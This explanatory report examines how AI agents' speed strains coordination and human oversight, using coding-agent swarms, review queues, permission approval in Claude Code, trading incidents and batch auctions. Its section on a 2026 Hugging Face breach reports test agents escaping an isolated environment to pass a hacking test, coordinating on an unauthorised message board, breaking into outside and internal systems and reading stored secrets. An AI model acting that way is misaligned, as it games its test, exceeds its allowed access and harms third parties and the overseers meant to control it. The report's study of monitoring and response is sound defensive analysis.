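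Working in parallel still cut research time by up to 90% for complex questions. Running five subagents in parallel could save at most 80%, or 54% if their completion times were exponentially distributed, so some of the gain must have come from each subagent using several tools at once.

A lead agent could also continue before every result is in. Waiting for only the first eight of ten agents takes 1.43m on average, less than half as long as waiting for all ten. Continuing early makes sense when the agents are looking for similar information, but not when each has an essential part of the answer.

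*Towards self-driving codebases* (Wilson Lin, 2026) describes how Cursor, a company that makes AI programming tools, changed its system in stages to stop agents from waiting for one another. In an early version, an agent called the executor assigned tasks to workers, and another agent judged the result at the end of each round. The slowest worker held up the whole system. Lin then let the executor keep planning without waiting for every worker, but it had too many jobs and began to pause at random and declare the work finished too soon.

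In the final version of the system, planners don't write code. Each worker edits its own copy of the code and sends a single report when it finishes, so a planner can respond to one worker's report while others are still working. The system ran for a week and saved about 1,000 changes an hour at its peak.

### Locks and collisions

Agents that edit the same file can block each other even if they don't need each other's results. A lock prevents collisions by letting only one agent edit at a time. Lin's *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* (2026) describes Cursor's first attempt, in which agents of equal rank claimed tasks in a shared file protected by a lock. Twenty agents got through only as much work as two or three, and spent most of their time waiting. Some held the lock too long, didn't release it, or failed while holding it.

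If each agent works for w seconds without the lock and then holds it for h seconds, at most (w + h) ÷ h agents can stay busy. If queueing alone explained Cursor's result, each agent must have held the lock for a third to a half of its working time.

One slow agent delays every agent that shares a lock with it. Suppose twenty agents take turns holding a lock for 5.5 seconds each, so a full round takes 110 seconds. If one of them holds it for 31 seconds instead, the round takes 135.5 seconds, and every agent gets 19% less work done in the same time.

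Cursor replaced the lock with a rule that lets agents read the file freely but rejects an agent's edit if the file has changed since that agent read it. Lin found this simpler and more robust, but it puts slow agents at a large disadvantage. Suppose other agents edit the file at random, once every 20 seconds on average. The chance that the file stays unchanged while an agent works for t seconds is e^(−t/20).

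| Time per attempt | Chance of success | Average time until a change succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| 5.5 s | 76% | 7 s |
| 31 s | 21% | 146 s |

The fast agent works less than six times as fast as the slow one but gets its change accepted twenty times as quickly. The rule also favours small edits, which an agent can finish before anything else changes. Cursor's agents did avoid difficult tasks and make small, safe changes, though Lin attributes this to the lack of a hierarchy.

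Without a lock or a check, whichever agent saves last erases the other's work. If a slow agent spends half a minute rewriting a page of code, a fast one may replace that page several times before the slow one finishes. Version control software can detect such conflicts, but someone still has to resolve them. According to Lin's *Agent swarms and the new model economics* (2026), worker agents resolve conflicts badly, usually by overwriting the other change or abandoning their own.

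Cursor tested an old and a new version of its system by having each rebuild SQLite, a widely used database program, from its 835-page manual. With the model Grok 4.5, the old version saved about 68,000 changes in roughly two hours and produced more than 70,000 conflicts. One file had 7,771 of these conflicts, involving 1,173 agents. The new version had fewer than 1,000 conflicts in four hours, and no more than 47 in any one file.

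The new version uses a neutral agent to resolve conflicts, blocks changes to oversized files until another agent has split them up, and makes planners record their design decisions in shared documents. But conflicts fell mostly because the new version made fewer changes. The old version had saved changes about 70 times as fast. Assuming the new version kept a steady pace, conflicts per change fell only from about one to at most about a half.

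The new version made changes more slowly but passed 80% of the tests in four hours, while Cursor had to stop the old one within two hours. The number of changes per hour is a poor measure of how quickly a team is progressing. Cursor was comparing its own products, and it changed several things at once, so the result doesn't show which change helped most.

A single checkpoint for all the work can also become a bottleneck. At 1,000 changes an hour, one agent checking every change has 3.6 seconds for each, and a human reviewer would delay the work far more. Cursor had such an agent and removed it. It also stopped requiring every change to be free of errors, because one typo could halt the whole system while many agents tried to fix it and got in each other's way.

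### Correcting the same error at once

Two agents fixing the same error can overcorrect, even if either would have fixed it correctly alone. Suppose two agents manage a website's servers and both see that the site is 20 servers short. Each orders 20, so the site ends up with 20 too many. If each then cancels 20, the site is 20 short again.

More gradual corrections avoid this problem if the agents have fresh information. If their information is old, they keep ordering servers after the shortage has ended. Let x be the shortage, k the combined rate at which the agents correct it, and d the age of their information. Then

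dx/dt = −k · x(t − d)

The outcome depends on k multiplied by d. If kd is below about 0.37, the shortage disappears without an overshoot. Between 0.37 and 1.57, the number of servers swings above and below the target, but the swings die out. Above 1.57, the swings keep growing.

The value 1.57 comes from the case where the shortage swings forever without growing or shrinking, as in x = cos(kt). The shortage then changes at a rate of −k · sin(kt), and the agents' correction is −k · cos(kt − kd). The two are equal when kd is π/2, or about 1.57. The agents' information is then a quarter of a cycle old, so they correct hardest just as the shortage reaches zero.

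Suppose an agent corrects 4% of the shortage per second, using information that is 31 seconds old. When it works alone, kd is 0.04 × 31 = 1.24, so the swings eventually die out. If a second, identical agent joins it, kd doubles to 2.48 and the swings grow, so the two together do worse than either would alone.

If one agent's information is older than the other's, the equation needs a separate delay for each agent's correction. The table shows how much of the shortage each agent can correct per second before the swings start to grow.

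| Age of the two agents' information | Limit for each agent |
|---|---|
| 31 s and 31 s | 2.5% per second |
| 5.5 s and 31 s | 9.4% per second |
| 5.5 s and 5.5 s | 14.3% per second |

Replacing one of the slow agents with a fast one nearly quadruples the limit, even though the other is no faster. The agents could also correct less at a time, or subtract recent orders from the shortage they see.

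Similar delays arise in reinforcement learning, which trains programs by trial and error. *Structural Equivalence and Learning Dynamics in Delayed MARL* (2026) distinguishes observation delay, where an agent sees an earlier state of the world, from action delay, where its action takes effect later. Each agent can have its own kind and length of delay.

*Reinforcement Learning via Conservative Agent for Environments with Random Delays* (2025) reports that only the total delay matters for a single agent. Ten seconds lost to an old reading, slow reasoning or a server's start-up would therefore have the same effect. Fu, Chen and colleagues (2025) argue in *Rainbow Delay Compensation* that this equivalence fails with several agents, because each agent's delayed actions also change the conditions the others face. *Structural Equivalence and Learning Dynamics in Delayed MARL*, by contrast, sets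 out a formal equivalence for several agents.

Fu and colleagues studied agents that receive information about each teammate or opponent with a different delay. An agent might know its own current position, one teammate's position from one step ago and another's from three steps ago. In simulated movement and combat games, agents trained with standard methods did much worse under such delays.

The researchers then trained a second network to estimate the current situation from the old observations and the agent's recent actions. Training began with undelayed information and gradually replaced it with these estimates. In some scenarios, the agents did as well as they would have without delay.

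Estimating the present also takes time. One version of the network makes the estimate in a single pass, while another works forward one step at a time. Fu and colleagues recommend the single-pass version when delays are similar and decisions are urgent, and the step-by-step version when delays vary. Both are small networks trained for a particular game. A language-model agent would at least need timestamps on its messages to make a similar correction.

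### Defusing a bomb by talking

In the video game *Keep Talking and Nobody Explodes*, two players defuse a bomb against a countdown. Only the Defuser can see and handle the bomb, and only the Expert has the manual. The Defuser might describe a row of coloured wires, and the Expert would look up which one to cut. *GPTNT* (Parekh, McCallum and colleagues, 2026) turned the game into a test for AI models.

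Each bomb in the main test has three or four puzzles and a limit of three or five minutes. Each of the first two mistakes speeds up the timer, and the third sets off the bomb. In real-time mode, the timer runs while the models generate their replies. If the Defuser takes ten seconds to reply, the Expert may finish three or four turns in that time, and the Defuser then receives all the Expert's messages at once. In paused mode, the players alternate and the timer stops while either is generating. Each Defuser turn then uses about three seconds of the timer, and Expert turns use none.

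Five models each played both roles, with one attempt at each of ten bombs. None defused any in real time. With the timer paused, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.2 defused one each. Ten pairs of people playing in real time defused an average of 2.8 of the same ten bombs, though they could talk aloud instead of typing.

Parekh and colleagues also gave each model 110 simpler bombs with only one puzzle.

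| Model in both roles | Defused in real time | Defused with timer paused |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 12.7% | 39.1% |
| GPT-5.2 | 8.2% | 38.2% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 14.5% | 20.9% |
| InternVL 3.5 38B | 4.5% | 12.7% |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 7.3% | 10.9% |
| Average | 9.5% | 24.4% |

Pausing the timer more than doubled the average success rate, but the models still failed three times out of four, so speed was not their only problem. Sonnet and Gemini were only two bombs apart in real time, but with the timer paused, Sonnet defused almost twice as many as Gemini.

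The effect of time was clearest on a puzzle in which the Defuser clicks through letters to find a password. Sonnet solved two of ten in real time and all ten with the timer paused. It needed about 44 clicks per puzzle, but in real time it made only about 34 before the timer ran out.

On the larger bombs, pausing the timer mostly changed how GPT-5.2 failed. The share of its failures caused by mistakes rose from 10% to 67%, because without the pause, time often ran out before the model could make three mistakes.

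In early tests, models used more than 4,000 reasoning tokens per turn, which took about a minute, or a fifth to a third of the time available. Parekh and colleagues therefore turned off extended reasoning wherever they could and capped each reply at 1,000 tokens. At the same output speed, a 1,000-token reply takes 15 seconds, so a Defuser that always used the full allowance would get only 20 turns in five minutes, compared with 100 in the paused mode. A 200-token reply takes about three seconds, the same as a turn in the paused mode.

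Some models had also learned parts of the manual in training. Playing alone without the manual and with the timer paused, they still defused 16.9% of the simple bombs on average, compared with 2.7% for random actions. The scores therefore reflect this prior knowledge as well as cooperation. Newer models have since replaced the ones tested.

Parekh and colleagues paired different models only with the timer paused, so GPTNT doesn't directly test a fast agent working with a slow one. In those pairs, the choice of Defuser mattered more than that of Expert, with average success ranging from 8.9% to 31.5% across Defusers and from 15.5% to 28.0% across Experts. A team might therefore want its strongest model as the Defuser. But only the Defuser can touch the bomb, so in real time a slow model may hurt the team more in that role. Running the mixed pairs with the timer on would show which effect is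 larger.

### A slow planner with fast workers

Teams can benefit from unequal speeds if they need the slow agent only occasionally. Suppose a job consists of one plan and 20 steps, each needing one reply. A strong model takes 31 seconds per reply and a weaker one 5.5.

| Who does what | Total time |
|---|---|
| Strong model does everything | 651 s |
| Weaker model does everything | 116 s |
| Strong model plans, weaker one carries out the steps | 141 s |
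| As above, but the strong model also approves each step | 761 s |

Having the strong model write the plan adds about 26 seconds, so it saves time if a better plan avoids at least five wasted steps. If the strong model also has to approve every step, the team takes longer than the strong model would alone.

The plan also has to stay valid while the workers carry it out. Central control by one strong model lost nearly all its benefit in the fastest version of the shooting game ROAR.

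Lin's SQLite test measured the cost of several such combinations. *Cursor's agent swarm suggests cheaper models can handle most coding*, published in The Decoder, gives the total for each.

| Planner | Workers | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Composer 2.5 | $1,339 |
| Grok 4.5 | Grok 4.5 | $1,928 |
| Claude Fable 5 | Composer 2.5 | $2,234 |
| GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.5 | $10,565 |

All four combinations had passed between 73% and 85% of the tests after four hours, and all eventually passed every test. The workers generated most of the text in every run, so their price mattered a lot. They cost $9,373 in the GPT-5.5 run and $411 when Composer worked for Opus.

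A cheaper planner didn't always make the whole job cheaper. Fable's planning cost slightly less than Opus's because Fable used far fewer tokens, though each cost about twice as much. But Fable's workers needed several times as many tokens as Opus's, so its whole run cost $895 more.

Lin describes the workers as generally faster and cheaper but reports no response times, so the experiment shows only a saving in money. The advice that the slow GPT-6.1 Sol wrote between games is better evidence of a benefit under time pressure, because it improved the fast model Jev's scores without making Jev wait.

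## Agents that act faster than people can check them

Waiting for a person's approval slows agents down even more than waiting for approval from a slow model, so organisations often let agents continue before anyone has checked their work. Mistakes can then accumulate until somebody notices.

### The review queue

Suppose agents submit s items an hour to a person who can review m. In the standard model of a queue with one server, items arrive at random and review times are exponentially distributed. Let W be the average time, in hours, from submission to clearance. A new item then finds s·W items ahead of it on average, and the reviewer needs 1/m hours for each of those and for the new one:

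W = (s·W + 1) ÷ m

Solving for W gives

W = 1 ÷ (m − s)

The table shows the result for a person who can review ten items an hour.

| Items submitted per hour | Share of time the reviewer is busy | Average time to clearance |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 50% | 12 minutes |
| 8 | 80% | 30 minutes |
| 9.5 | 95% | 2 hours |
| 10 or more | 100% | never settles |

If reviewers can check an average of ten items an hour, doubling the agents' output from four items an hour to eight raises the average time an item spends in review, including waiting, from 10 minutes to 30. Doubling output from five to ten leaves the queue with no stable average length. At twelve an hour, the backlog grows by about two items an hour and reaches about 16 by the end of an eight-hour day.

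If agents don't wait for approval, the number of actions they take before somebody stops them is

actions per hour × (hours to notice + hours to decide + hours to stop)

An agent that acts every 5.5 seconds takes about 650 actions in an hour. The number of actions to check or undo doubles if the agent is twice as fast or if people take twice as long to intervene.

A reviewer who falls behind can read a sample of the submissions, approve submissions without reading them, or leave the checking to another program. If 20 submissions arrive an hour, reading 40% of them brings the load back to eight an hour and the wait to half an hour, but leaves 60% unread.

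### Code review at a company that doubled its output

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 developers at a software company. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double output within a year. The company measured output in pull requests, which are proposed code changes that a colleague normally reviews before they go into the product.

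By April 2026, the average active developer was submitting 44.3 pull requests a month, 2.09 times the early 2025 average of 21.2. AI tools may not explain the whole increase. He and colleagues estimate that the tools raised output to 1.46 times its previous level, after allowing for changes that affected all developers in the same month.

The company's total pull requests grew to 3.1 times their earlier level, because it also had more active developers. The number of reviewers grew only 1.5 times.

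| Share of pull requests | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
| Reviewed by a person who wrote a comment | 39% | 21% |
| Approved by a person without comment | about 50% | about 50% |
| Reviewed by an AI program | 19% | 84% |

Based on these figures, people reviewed about 2.4 times as many pull requests as before, but the number that got no human review grew about ninefold. The typical reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, while the number they approved without comment roughly doubled.

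Careful review also stayed slow. Among pull requests that received a written comment, the slowest tenth originally took at least 63 hours from the first saved change to the end of review. That figure peaked at about 114 hours and was still around 73 in 2026. The company's overall delays fell mainly because fewer pull requests went through this kind of review.

The lighter review caused no obvious drop in quality. Developers later reversed a slightly smaller share of changes than before, and they were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. But these measures don't capture service failures or code that has become hard to maintain. The company also had unlimited budgets for AI tools, so He and colleagues treat its productivity gain as an upper bound rather than as typical of the industry.

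Human review in open-source projects shows a similar but less clear pattern. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers AI projects from 224 organisations. People reviewed about 80% of pull requests with no trace of AI, and the share was typically about 8 percentage points lower for pull requests with a trace of AI. The gap disappears when the analysis weights the data by contributor, which suggests that a few prolific contributors account for it.

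The review rate fell below 30% for contributors the study calls "fleet operators", apparently people who run many agents at once. It had been only about 50% in early 2024, before the study could detect any AI use, so greater speed may have worsened an existing problem. *On Autopilot?* (2026), another study of open-source projects, found that most pull requests written by a person with AI closed without any explicit review.

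### Approving actions one at a time

Some agents ask for permission before each action, so their users face many small decisions instead of a few large ones. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, originally asked before running a command or changing a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the resulting "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

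Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97% of permission requests. Most of the requests were probably harmless, so the approval rate alone doesn't prove that people were careless. But in an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, the company replaced one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command, and only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it. Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more requests.

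A faster agent can therefore make its user review requests less well, because it reaches the fiftieth request sooner. The testers were working in a test environment rather than on their own projects, so they may have been less careful than usual. But they knew someone was evaluating them, though not what the test was about.

Anthropic's alternative is to have a second program check each action. In the same test, this program blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, or 89%, and its performance didn't decline as sessions got longer. Dangerous commands were almost eight times as likely to get past a person as past the program. However, Anthropic was evaluating its own product, and it still recommends that people review high-stakes changes.

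Automating one check can also lengthen the queue for another. Anthropic says business customers who adopted the automatic mode produced about 25% more pull requests. In the queue example, a 25% increase would raise submissions from eight an hour to ten, and the wait would keep growing instead of averaging half an hour.

Many users had already stopped approving every action. According to jc-aiwiki, a secondary summary of an Anthropic study from early 2026, automatic approval rose from 20% among new users to more than 40% among those with at least 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, at a rate of about 9% compared with 5% for new users. They may have been watching the agent and stepping in when something looked wrong, instead of approving each step.

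The comparison doesn't show that experience alone caused the change. Anthropic points out, in a text reposted in The Greek Courier's *measuring ai agent autonomy in practice* (2026), that Claude Code required manual approval by default, so some users may have changed the settings to suit themselves as they got to know the product. By August 2026, according to Anthropic, a quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off.

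People check larger decisions more carefully. Claude Code users rejected 39% of the plans the agent proposed, compared with 3% of its requests to take individual actions. Some users may have preferred a different approach, but the gap suggests that asking people to approve a plan makes better use of their attention than asking them to approve every command.

### Instructions that go out of date

A plan that the principal approves in advance can become wrong before the agent carries it out.

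Suppose a shop's manager tells the sales agent in the evening to sell refurbished laptops for $620. The shop buys each laptop from a supplier for $580 after making the sale. At midnight, the supplier raises its price to $630, and the manager finds out at seven in the morning. If the agent sells 12 laptops an hour, by then it has sold 84 at a loss of $10 each, or $840 in all. A clerk who sold two an hour would have lost $140. Anybody comparing the agent's sales with its instructions would find no error.

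The manager could avoid this loss by telling the agent to stop if the supplier charges more than $600, but that protects the shop only from changes the manager foresees. An instruction that expires unless the manager renews it also limits the damage from unforeseen changes.

How often the manager should check depends on the agent's speed. Let k be the cost of a check, c the number of relevant changes per hour, a the number of actions per hour, and l the loss from each outdated action. If the manager checks every T hours and changes are rare, each change goes unnoticed for T/2 hours on average. The total cost per hour is

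k ÷ T + c·a·l·T ÷ 2

which is lowest when

T = √(2k ÷ (c·a·l))

If a check costs $5 of the manager's time and a relevant change happens once every hundred hours, the manager should check about every 2.9 hours. If the agent sold laptops four times as fast, the manager should check twice as often. Faster agents should therefore be checked more often, but the frequency of checks should rise less than proportionally with speed.

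### The Flash Crash

A famous example of a program following unsuitable instructions comes from the US stock market. On 6 May 2010, a large fund began selling 75,000 futures contracts on the S&P 500 index, worth about $4.1 billion. *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010*, a report by the US market regulators, the CFTC and the SEC, describes what happened.

The fund's program started at 2:32 p.m. and was set to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time. That limit would normally have kept the program from overwhelming the market. But high-frequency traders bought many of the contracts and quickly resold them to each other, which raised the volume, so the program sold faster.

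By 2:45 p.m., few other buyers remained. In 14 seconds, high-frequency traders traded more than 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their holdings. At 2:45:28, an automatic safeguard paused futures trading for five seconds, and prices began to recover soon after trading resumed. Some individual shares kept falling, and a few sold for a cent. By about 3:00 p.m., most shares had returned to normal prices.

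People had no realistic chance to intervene in the 14 seconds before the pause. They had about 13 minutes after the program started, but for most of that time an observer would have seen only a large sale in a falling market.

### Knight Capital

In August 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital lost more than $460 million in about 45 minutes. According to the SEC's 2013 order against the firm, a technician had installed new trading software on only seven of eight servers. On the eighth, orders meant for the new software activated old code that kept sending orders after it should have stopped.

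Between 8:01 a.m. and the market's opening at 9:30 on 1 August, Knight's system sent staff 97 automatic emails that mentioned the error. The firm hadn't designed these emails as alerts, and staff didn't generally read them when they arrived.

Once trading started, the faulty server turned 212 customer orders into more than four million trades, about 1,500 a second. Staff soon noticed the problem but couldn't find its cause. In one attempted fix, they removed the new software from the seven servers where it worked, which activated the old code on those servers too. They needed about 45 minutes to stop the system, at an average cost of about $10 million a minute.

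### The Hugging Face breach

The July 2026 breach of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, took place over days. OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, in an environment it meant to isolate from the internet. The agents got out of that environment and broke into Hugging Face while looking for ways to pass the test. The dates and UTC times below come from OpenAI's technical report.

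| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| 26 May | Reached the internet by a route OpenAI hadn't intended | An internal team noticed some of the activity around this time |
| 26–27 June | Took control of a shared internal service | Staff investigated an alert and advised that the test didn't need to stop |
| 4–7 July | Overloaded the service | Staff took it offline, rebuilt it and resumed testing |
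| 8 July | Reached the internet again | |
| 11–13 July | Broke into Hugging Face | |
| 16 July | | Hugging Face disclosed the attack |
| 19 July, 12:03 | Were breaking further into OpenAI's own systems | A monitoring tool raised an alert |
| 19 July, 17:37 | | Staff began stopping the tests |
| 20 July | | OpenAI connected the two incidents and informed Hugging Face |

OpenAI's agents first ran a command on Hugging Face's systems almost eight days before OpenAI received the alert that led it to stop the tests. Less than three hours after the alert, agents had read 956 of OpenAI's stored passwords, keys and other secrets. Staff began stopping the tests five and a half hours after the alert.

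METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, found in its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 agents had communicated through an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. More than 50 agents had sent over a thousand messages within a few hours of the first one.

The agents posted more than 70,000 messages and files in about five days, or roughly nine a minute. A person who spent ten seconds on each would need almost five working weeks to read them all. METR's three investigators had six days on OpenAI's premises, so they relied heavily on AI agents to analyse the material, though they describe these agents as often unreliable.

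But people could have noticed the problem without reading every message. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) emphasises that OpenAI had missed or failed to act on several earlier signs. The message board had existed in some form since May, but OpenAI says that in early July the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents didn't understand its significance.

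OpenAI now aims to notify staff within 30 minutes when its monitors detect worrying activity. The teams on call are supposed to pause the activity unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is false. A pause within an hour would have been soon enough to limit the Hugging Face attack, since the agents took almost 13 hours to get from one machine to administrative control of several groups of machines. OpenAI also says its new monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach, though it made this assessment knowing what to look for.

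In June 2026, agents also accessed a portal of Medicare, the US public health insurance programme for older people, and no one noticed for weeks.

### Price changes too fast for people

Some market events end before a person could react. Johnson and colleagues (2013), in *Abrupt rise of new machine ecology beyond human response time*, searched US share prices from 2006 to early 2011 for very fast crashes and spikes. They counted a crash or spike if the price moved in the same direction at least ten times in a row and changed by more than 0.8%, all within 1.5 seconds.

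Johnson and colleagues found 18,520 sudden stock-price crashes and spikes, or about 14 per trading day. The number rose sharply at durations below about a second, which is too short for people to take part. They explain this with a model in which many programs choose from a small number of strategies. When enough programs follow the same strategy, they all buy or sell at once and the price spikes or crashes. Very fast programs have less time to analyse information, so they may have fewer strategies to choose from.

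The data show how fast prices moved but not which traders moved them, so they can't establish that programs were reacting to one another. *Impact and recovery process of mini flash crashes* (Braun et al., 2018) reports that a single large order caused the largest part of the price change in at least 60% of the similar events it examined.

One large order can move a price several times in a few milliseconds by using up the offers at each price in turn. Golub, Keane and Poon (2012) also blame market rules for many of these rapid price moves. US rules at the time protected only the best price on each exchange, so a trader in a hurry could send an order that kept filling at much worse prices on one exchange while better prices remained on another.

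### Whether speed was the cause

One way to judge how speed affected these incidents is to imagine the agents acting ten times slower, with everything else unchanged.

Slowing down would probably have helped most in the Flash Crash. The fund whose large sale preceded the crash had once sold a similar amount over more than five hours, without a comparable crash. However, that earlier sale had taken price and time into account, and the market was calmer. Kirilenko and colleagues (2017) found that high-frequency traders hadn't changed their trading pattern when prices fell. The fund's unusually large sale was therefore a more likely trigger than the traders, although their speed may have made its effect worse.

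At a tenth of the speed, Knight might have lost about $46 million in the same 45 minutes. Speed greatly increased the loss, but the incorrect installation caused the fault. The firm had also been receiving warnings for an hour and a half before the market opened.

OpenAI's agents were not especially fast. Dubach, citing Hugging Face, reports about 17,600 recovered actions over four and a half days, or fewer than three a minute across all the agents. If they had been ten times slower, they would have taken five to six days to gain the control they gained in 13 hours. They would still have finished two days before the 19 July alert, unless Hugging Face had stopped them first. An alert that staff acted on in June would have protected Hugging Face more than slower agents would have. The same is true of the Medicare case, where nobody noticed for weeks.

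Poor permissions also contributed. OpenAI had given many agents the same login for a shared service, so agents that were supposed to work separately could exchange messages. Separate accounts without access to each other's activity would have made this harder, however fast the agents acted. Similarly, a limit on the total value of Knight's open trades could have stopped its system long before staff found the faulty server.

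Similar agents can also make the same mistake together. OpenAI says its hacking test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no model had ever solved, and that these 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Many copies of the same models therefore had the same reason to look for a way around the test.

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025), a report from the Cooperative AI Foundation, treats such problems as features of groups rather than of individual agents. It lists seven factors that make groups of agents risky, including feedback that destabilises a whole system and networks that spread errors. Speed isn't one of the seven, but it can make several of them worse. For example, if an error spreads from agent to agent every minute instead of every hour, people have much less time to contain it. However, slowing the agents down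 wouldn't make copies of one model less likely to share a mistake.

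## Rules that limit the advantage of speed

Exchanges, game developers and blockchain networks have tried to limit the advantage of speed with rules more selective than slowing every agent down. These include ignoring small differences in arrival time, delaying certain orders, equalising reaction times, selling priority and pausing activity.

### Clearing orders in batches

Budish and colleagues want stock exchanges to replace continuous trading with batch auctions, for example one every tenth of a second. During each interval, the exchange collects orders without matching them or showing them to other traders. It then executes all the trades in the batch at the price that lets the most shares change hands.

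In the earlier example, the market maker was offering a share at $100.10 when news raised the share's value to $101. If the market maker's cancellation reaches the exchange at any time before the interval ends, nobody can snipe the quote. If the cancellation comes too late, the batch might contain five orders for one share each.

| Arrival | Order | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Already posted | Market maker sells at $100.10 or more | Sells at $100.85 |
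| 31 ms | Firm A buys at up to $100.60 | No trade |
| 32 ms | Firm B buys at up to $100.90 | Buys at $100.85 |
| 58 ms | Investor sells at $100.80 or more | Sells at $100.85 |
| 90 ms | Firm C buys at up to $100.98 | Buys at $100.85 |

At any price from $100.80 to $100.90, two buyers and two sellers are willing to trade, and this exchange uses the midpoint, $100.85. In a continuous market, Firm A would have bought the share for $100.10 because its order arrived first, and the market maker would have lost 90 cents. In the batch, the market maker loses 15 cents. Firm A gets nothing because it bid too little, and Firm C trades even though its order arrived last.

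A small head start still helps if news breaks so close to the end of the interval that a fast firm can react in time and a slower one can't. But the average winning margin in the London races was 79 microseconds, less than 0.1% of a tenth-of-a-second interval. A fast firm that does get its order in also has to outbid other fast firms.

Some economists have proposed ending each interval at a random moment, so that nobody can aim for the deadline. Wah, Hurd and Wellman argue in *Strategic Market Choice* (2015) that this doesn't reduce the incentive to be fast. A head start is valuable for a short period before a fixed deadline, but if the deadline is random, it has a small chance of being valuable throughout the interval, and the expected benefit is the same.

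The rule for ties can also lead traders to compete on order size. Citadel Securities' *Continuous Trading vs Frequent Batch Auction* (2022) points out that if the exchange divides the available shares in proportion to order size, traders have a reason to send larger orders than they want filled.

### Whether fast traders would leave

A batch market works only if enough people use it. Wah and colleagues simulated 21 fast and 21 slow traders who could each choose between a continuous market and a batch market. The fast traders returned to update their orders twice as often as the slow ones. Each market also had some background traders who couldn't switch.

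The fast traders followed the slow ones into either market because they profited from the slow traders' outdated orders. The simulation had no stable outcome in which the two groups used different markets. In one setting, the slow traders' total gain was 8% higher when everyone used the batch market than when everyone used the continuous one, and the fast traders' gain was 4% lower. The combined gain was about 1% lower in that setting and about 2% higher in two others, so the batch market mainly moved money from fast traders to slow ones.

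In three of the four settings, everyone staying in the continuous market was also a stable outcome, because a trader who moved to the batch market alone would find few partners. A new batch market may therefore stay empty even if slow traders would prefer it once it was busy. With many more background traders, staying in the continuous market was no longer a stable outcome. The model can't show whether traders would race at the deadline instead, because they didn't choose when to submit their orders.

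### Taiwan's switch to continuous trading

Until March 2020, the Taiwan Stock Exchange cleared orders in batches about every five seconds. It then switched to continuous trading, which tests the proposal in reverse. *On the Effects of Continuous Trading* (Indriawan, Pascual and Shkilko, 2021) compared 100 large Taiwanese companies with similar Korean ones. Citadel Securities compared Taiwan with Hong Kong and reached almost the opposite conclusion.

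| Change after batches ended | Indriawan and colleagues | Citadel Securities |
|---|---|---|
| Quoted spread | 13.3% wider | Narrower, estimated indirectly |
| Spread investors actually paid | 5.1% wider | Not measured separately |
| Shares on offer | 3.4% fewer at the best prices | More than twice as many over five price levels |
| Trading volume | 5.8% higher | 15% higher |
| Volatility | 5.4% higher | 18% lower |

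Citadel Securities is a market maker with an interest in continuous trading, and its method is weaker. It estimates the spread from how much prices moved in two minutes, so a fall in volatility would look like a narrower spread. Volatility fell by only 5.5% in Taiwan, and the rest of the 18% fall it reports comes from a 12.5% rise in Hong Kong, the comparison market. It also compares whole years before and after the switch, so its data include the market turmoil at the start of the Covid pandemic, when the switch took place. Indriawan and colleagues' main comparison leaves out February to April 2020.

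Indriawan and colleagues also had to approximate the spread in the batch market, using the best orders left unfilled after each auction. But their results fit the sniping model. Market makers' losses to price changes after a trade rose by 36.4%, while their other costs and profits fell by 10.9%. In the least traded third of the stocks, the two changes cancelled out, so investors paid about the same as before. *Frequent Batch Auctions and Informed Trading* (Eibelshäuser and Smetak, 2022) cites another study of the Taiwanese switch, by Riccò and Wang, which also found lower spreads and lower volume under batches.

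Exchanges earn fees on every trade, including snipers' trades, so the higher volume helps explain why they prefer continuous trading. They also sell fast connections and data. In January 2019, periodic auctions accounted for only about 1.5% of European share trading.

### How long to wait

Delay hurts people who want to trade at once, and a batch can easily be too long. Taiwan shortened its interval from 25 seconds to 5 between 2010 and 2014, and Twu and Wang (2018), in *Call auction frequency and market quality*, found that the market improved overall. In two models that Eibelshäuser and Smetak review, the best interval is roughly half a second. Taiwan's experience with five-second batches is therefore weak evidence of how a batch of a tenth of a second would perform.

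*Welfare and Optimal Trading Frequency in Dynamic Double Auctions* shows that fast traders prefer auctions as often as possible, whereas slow traders tend to prefer fewer. When news arrives on a known schedule, traders' combined welfare is highest if auctions are held as often as the news arrives. When news arrives at random, auctions may need to be much more frequent.

Very short intervals between auctions bring back part of the advantage of speed. *Speed and Learning in High-Frequency Auctions* (Haas, Khapko and Zoican, 2016) shows that when a market holds auctions more often, a single fast trader is more likely to reach one alone. With nobody to bid against, that trader can keep the profit from the news.

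Batch auctions can also cost investors more than continuous trading when some traders have private information. A rush of buyers suggests that a share is worth more, but a market maker in a sealed batch doesn't know how many buyers will turn up. Eibelshäuser and Smetak show that market makers can then charge a markup that competition doesn't remove, and that this markup can exceed the cost of sniping in a continuous market if trading is busy and private information is common. They propose letting traders make their offers conditional on how far demand exceeds supply in the batch.

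### Collecting offers for a shopping agent

A marketplace for AI agents could use a simpler form of batching. It would collect offers for a set time, shuffle them, and only then show them to the buyer's agent.

The table uses the earlier example of two shops whose agents reply in two and six seconds on average, with a buyer's agent that takes the first offer it sees 90% of the time. It assumes that reply times are exponentially distributed. If neither offer arrives within the window, the buyer's agent takes the next one to arrive.

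| Collection window | Faster shop's sales | Slower shop's sales |
|---|---|---|
| None | 70% | 30% |
| 5 seconds | 69% | 31% |
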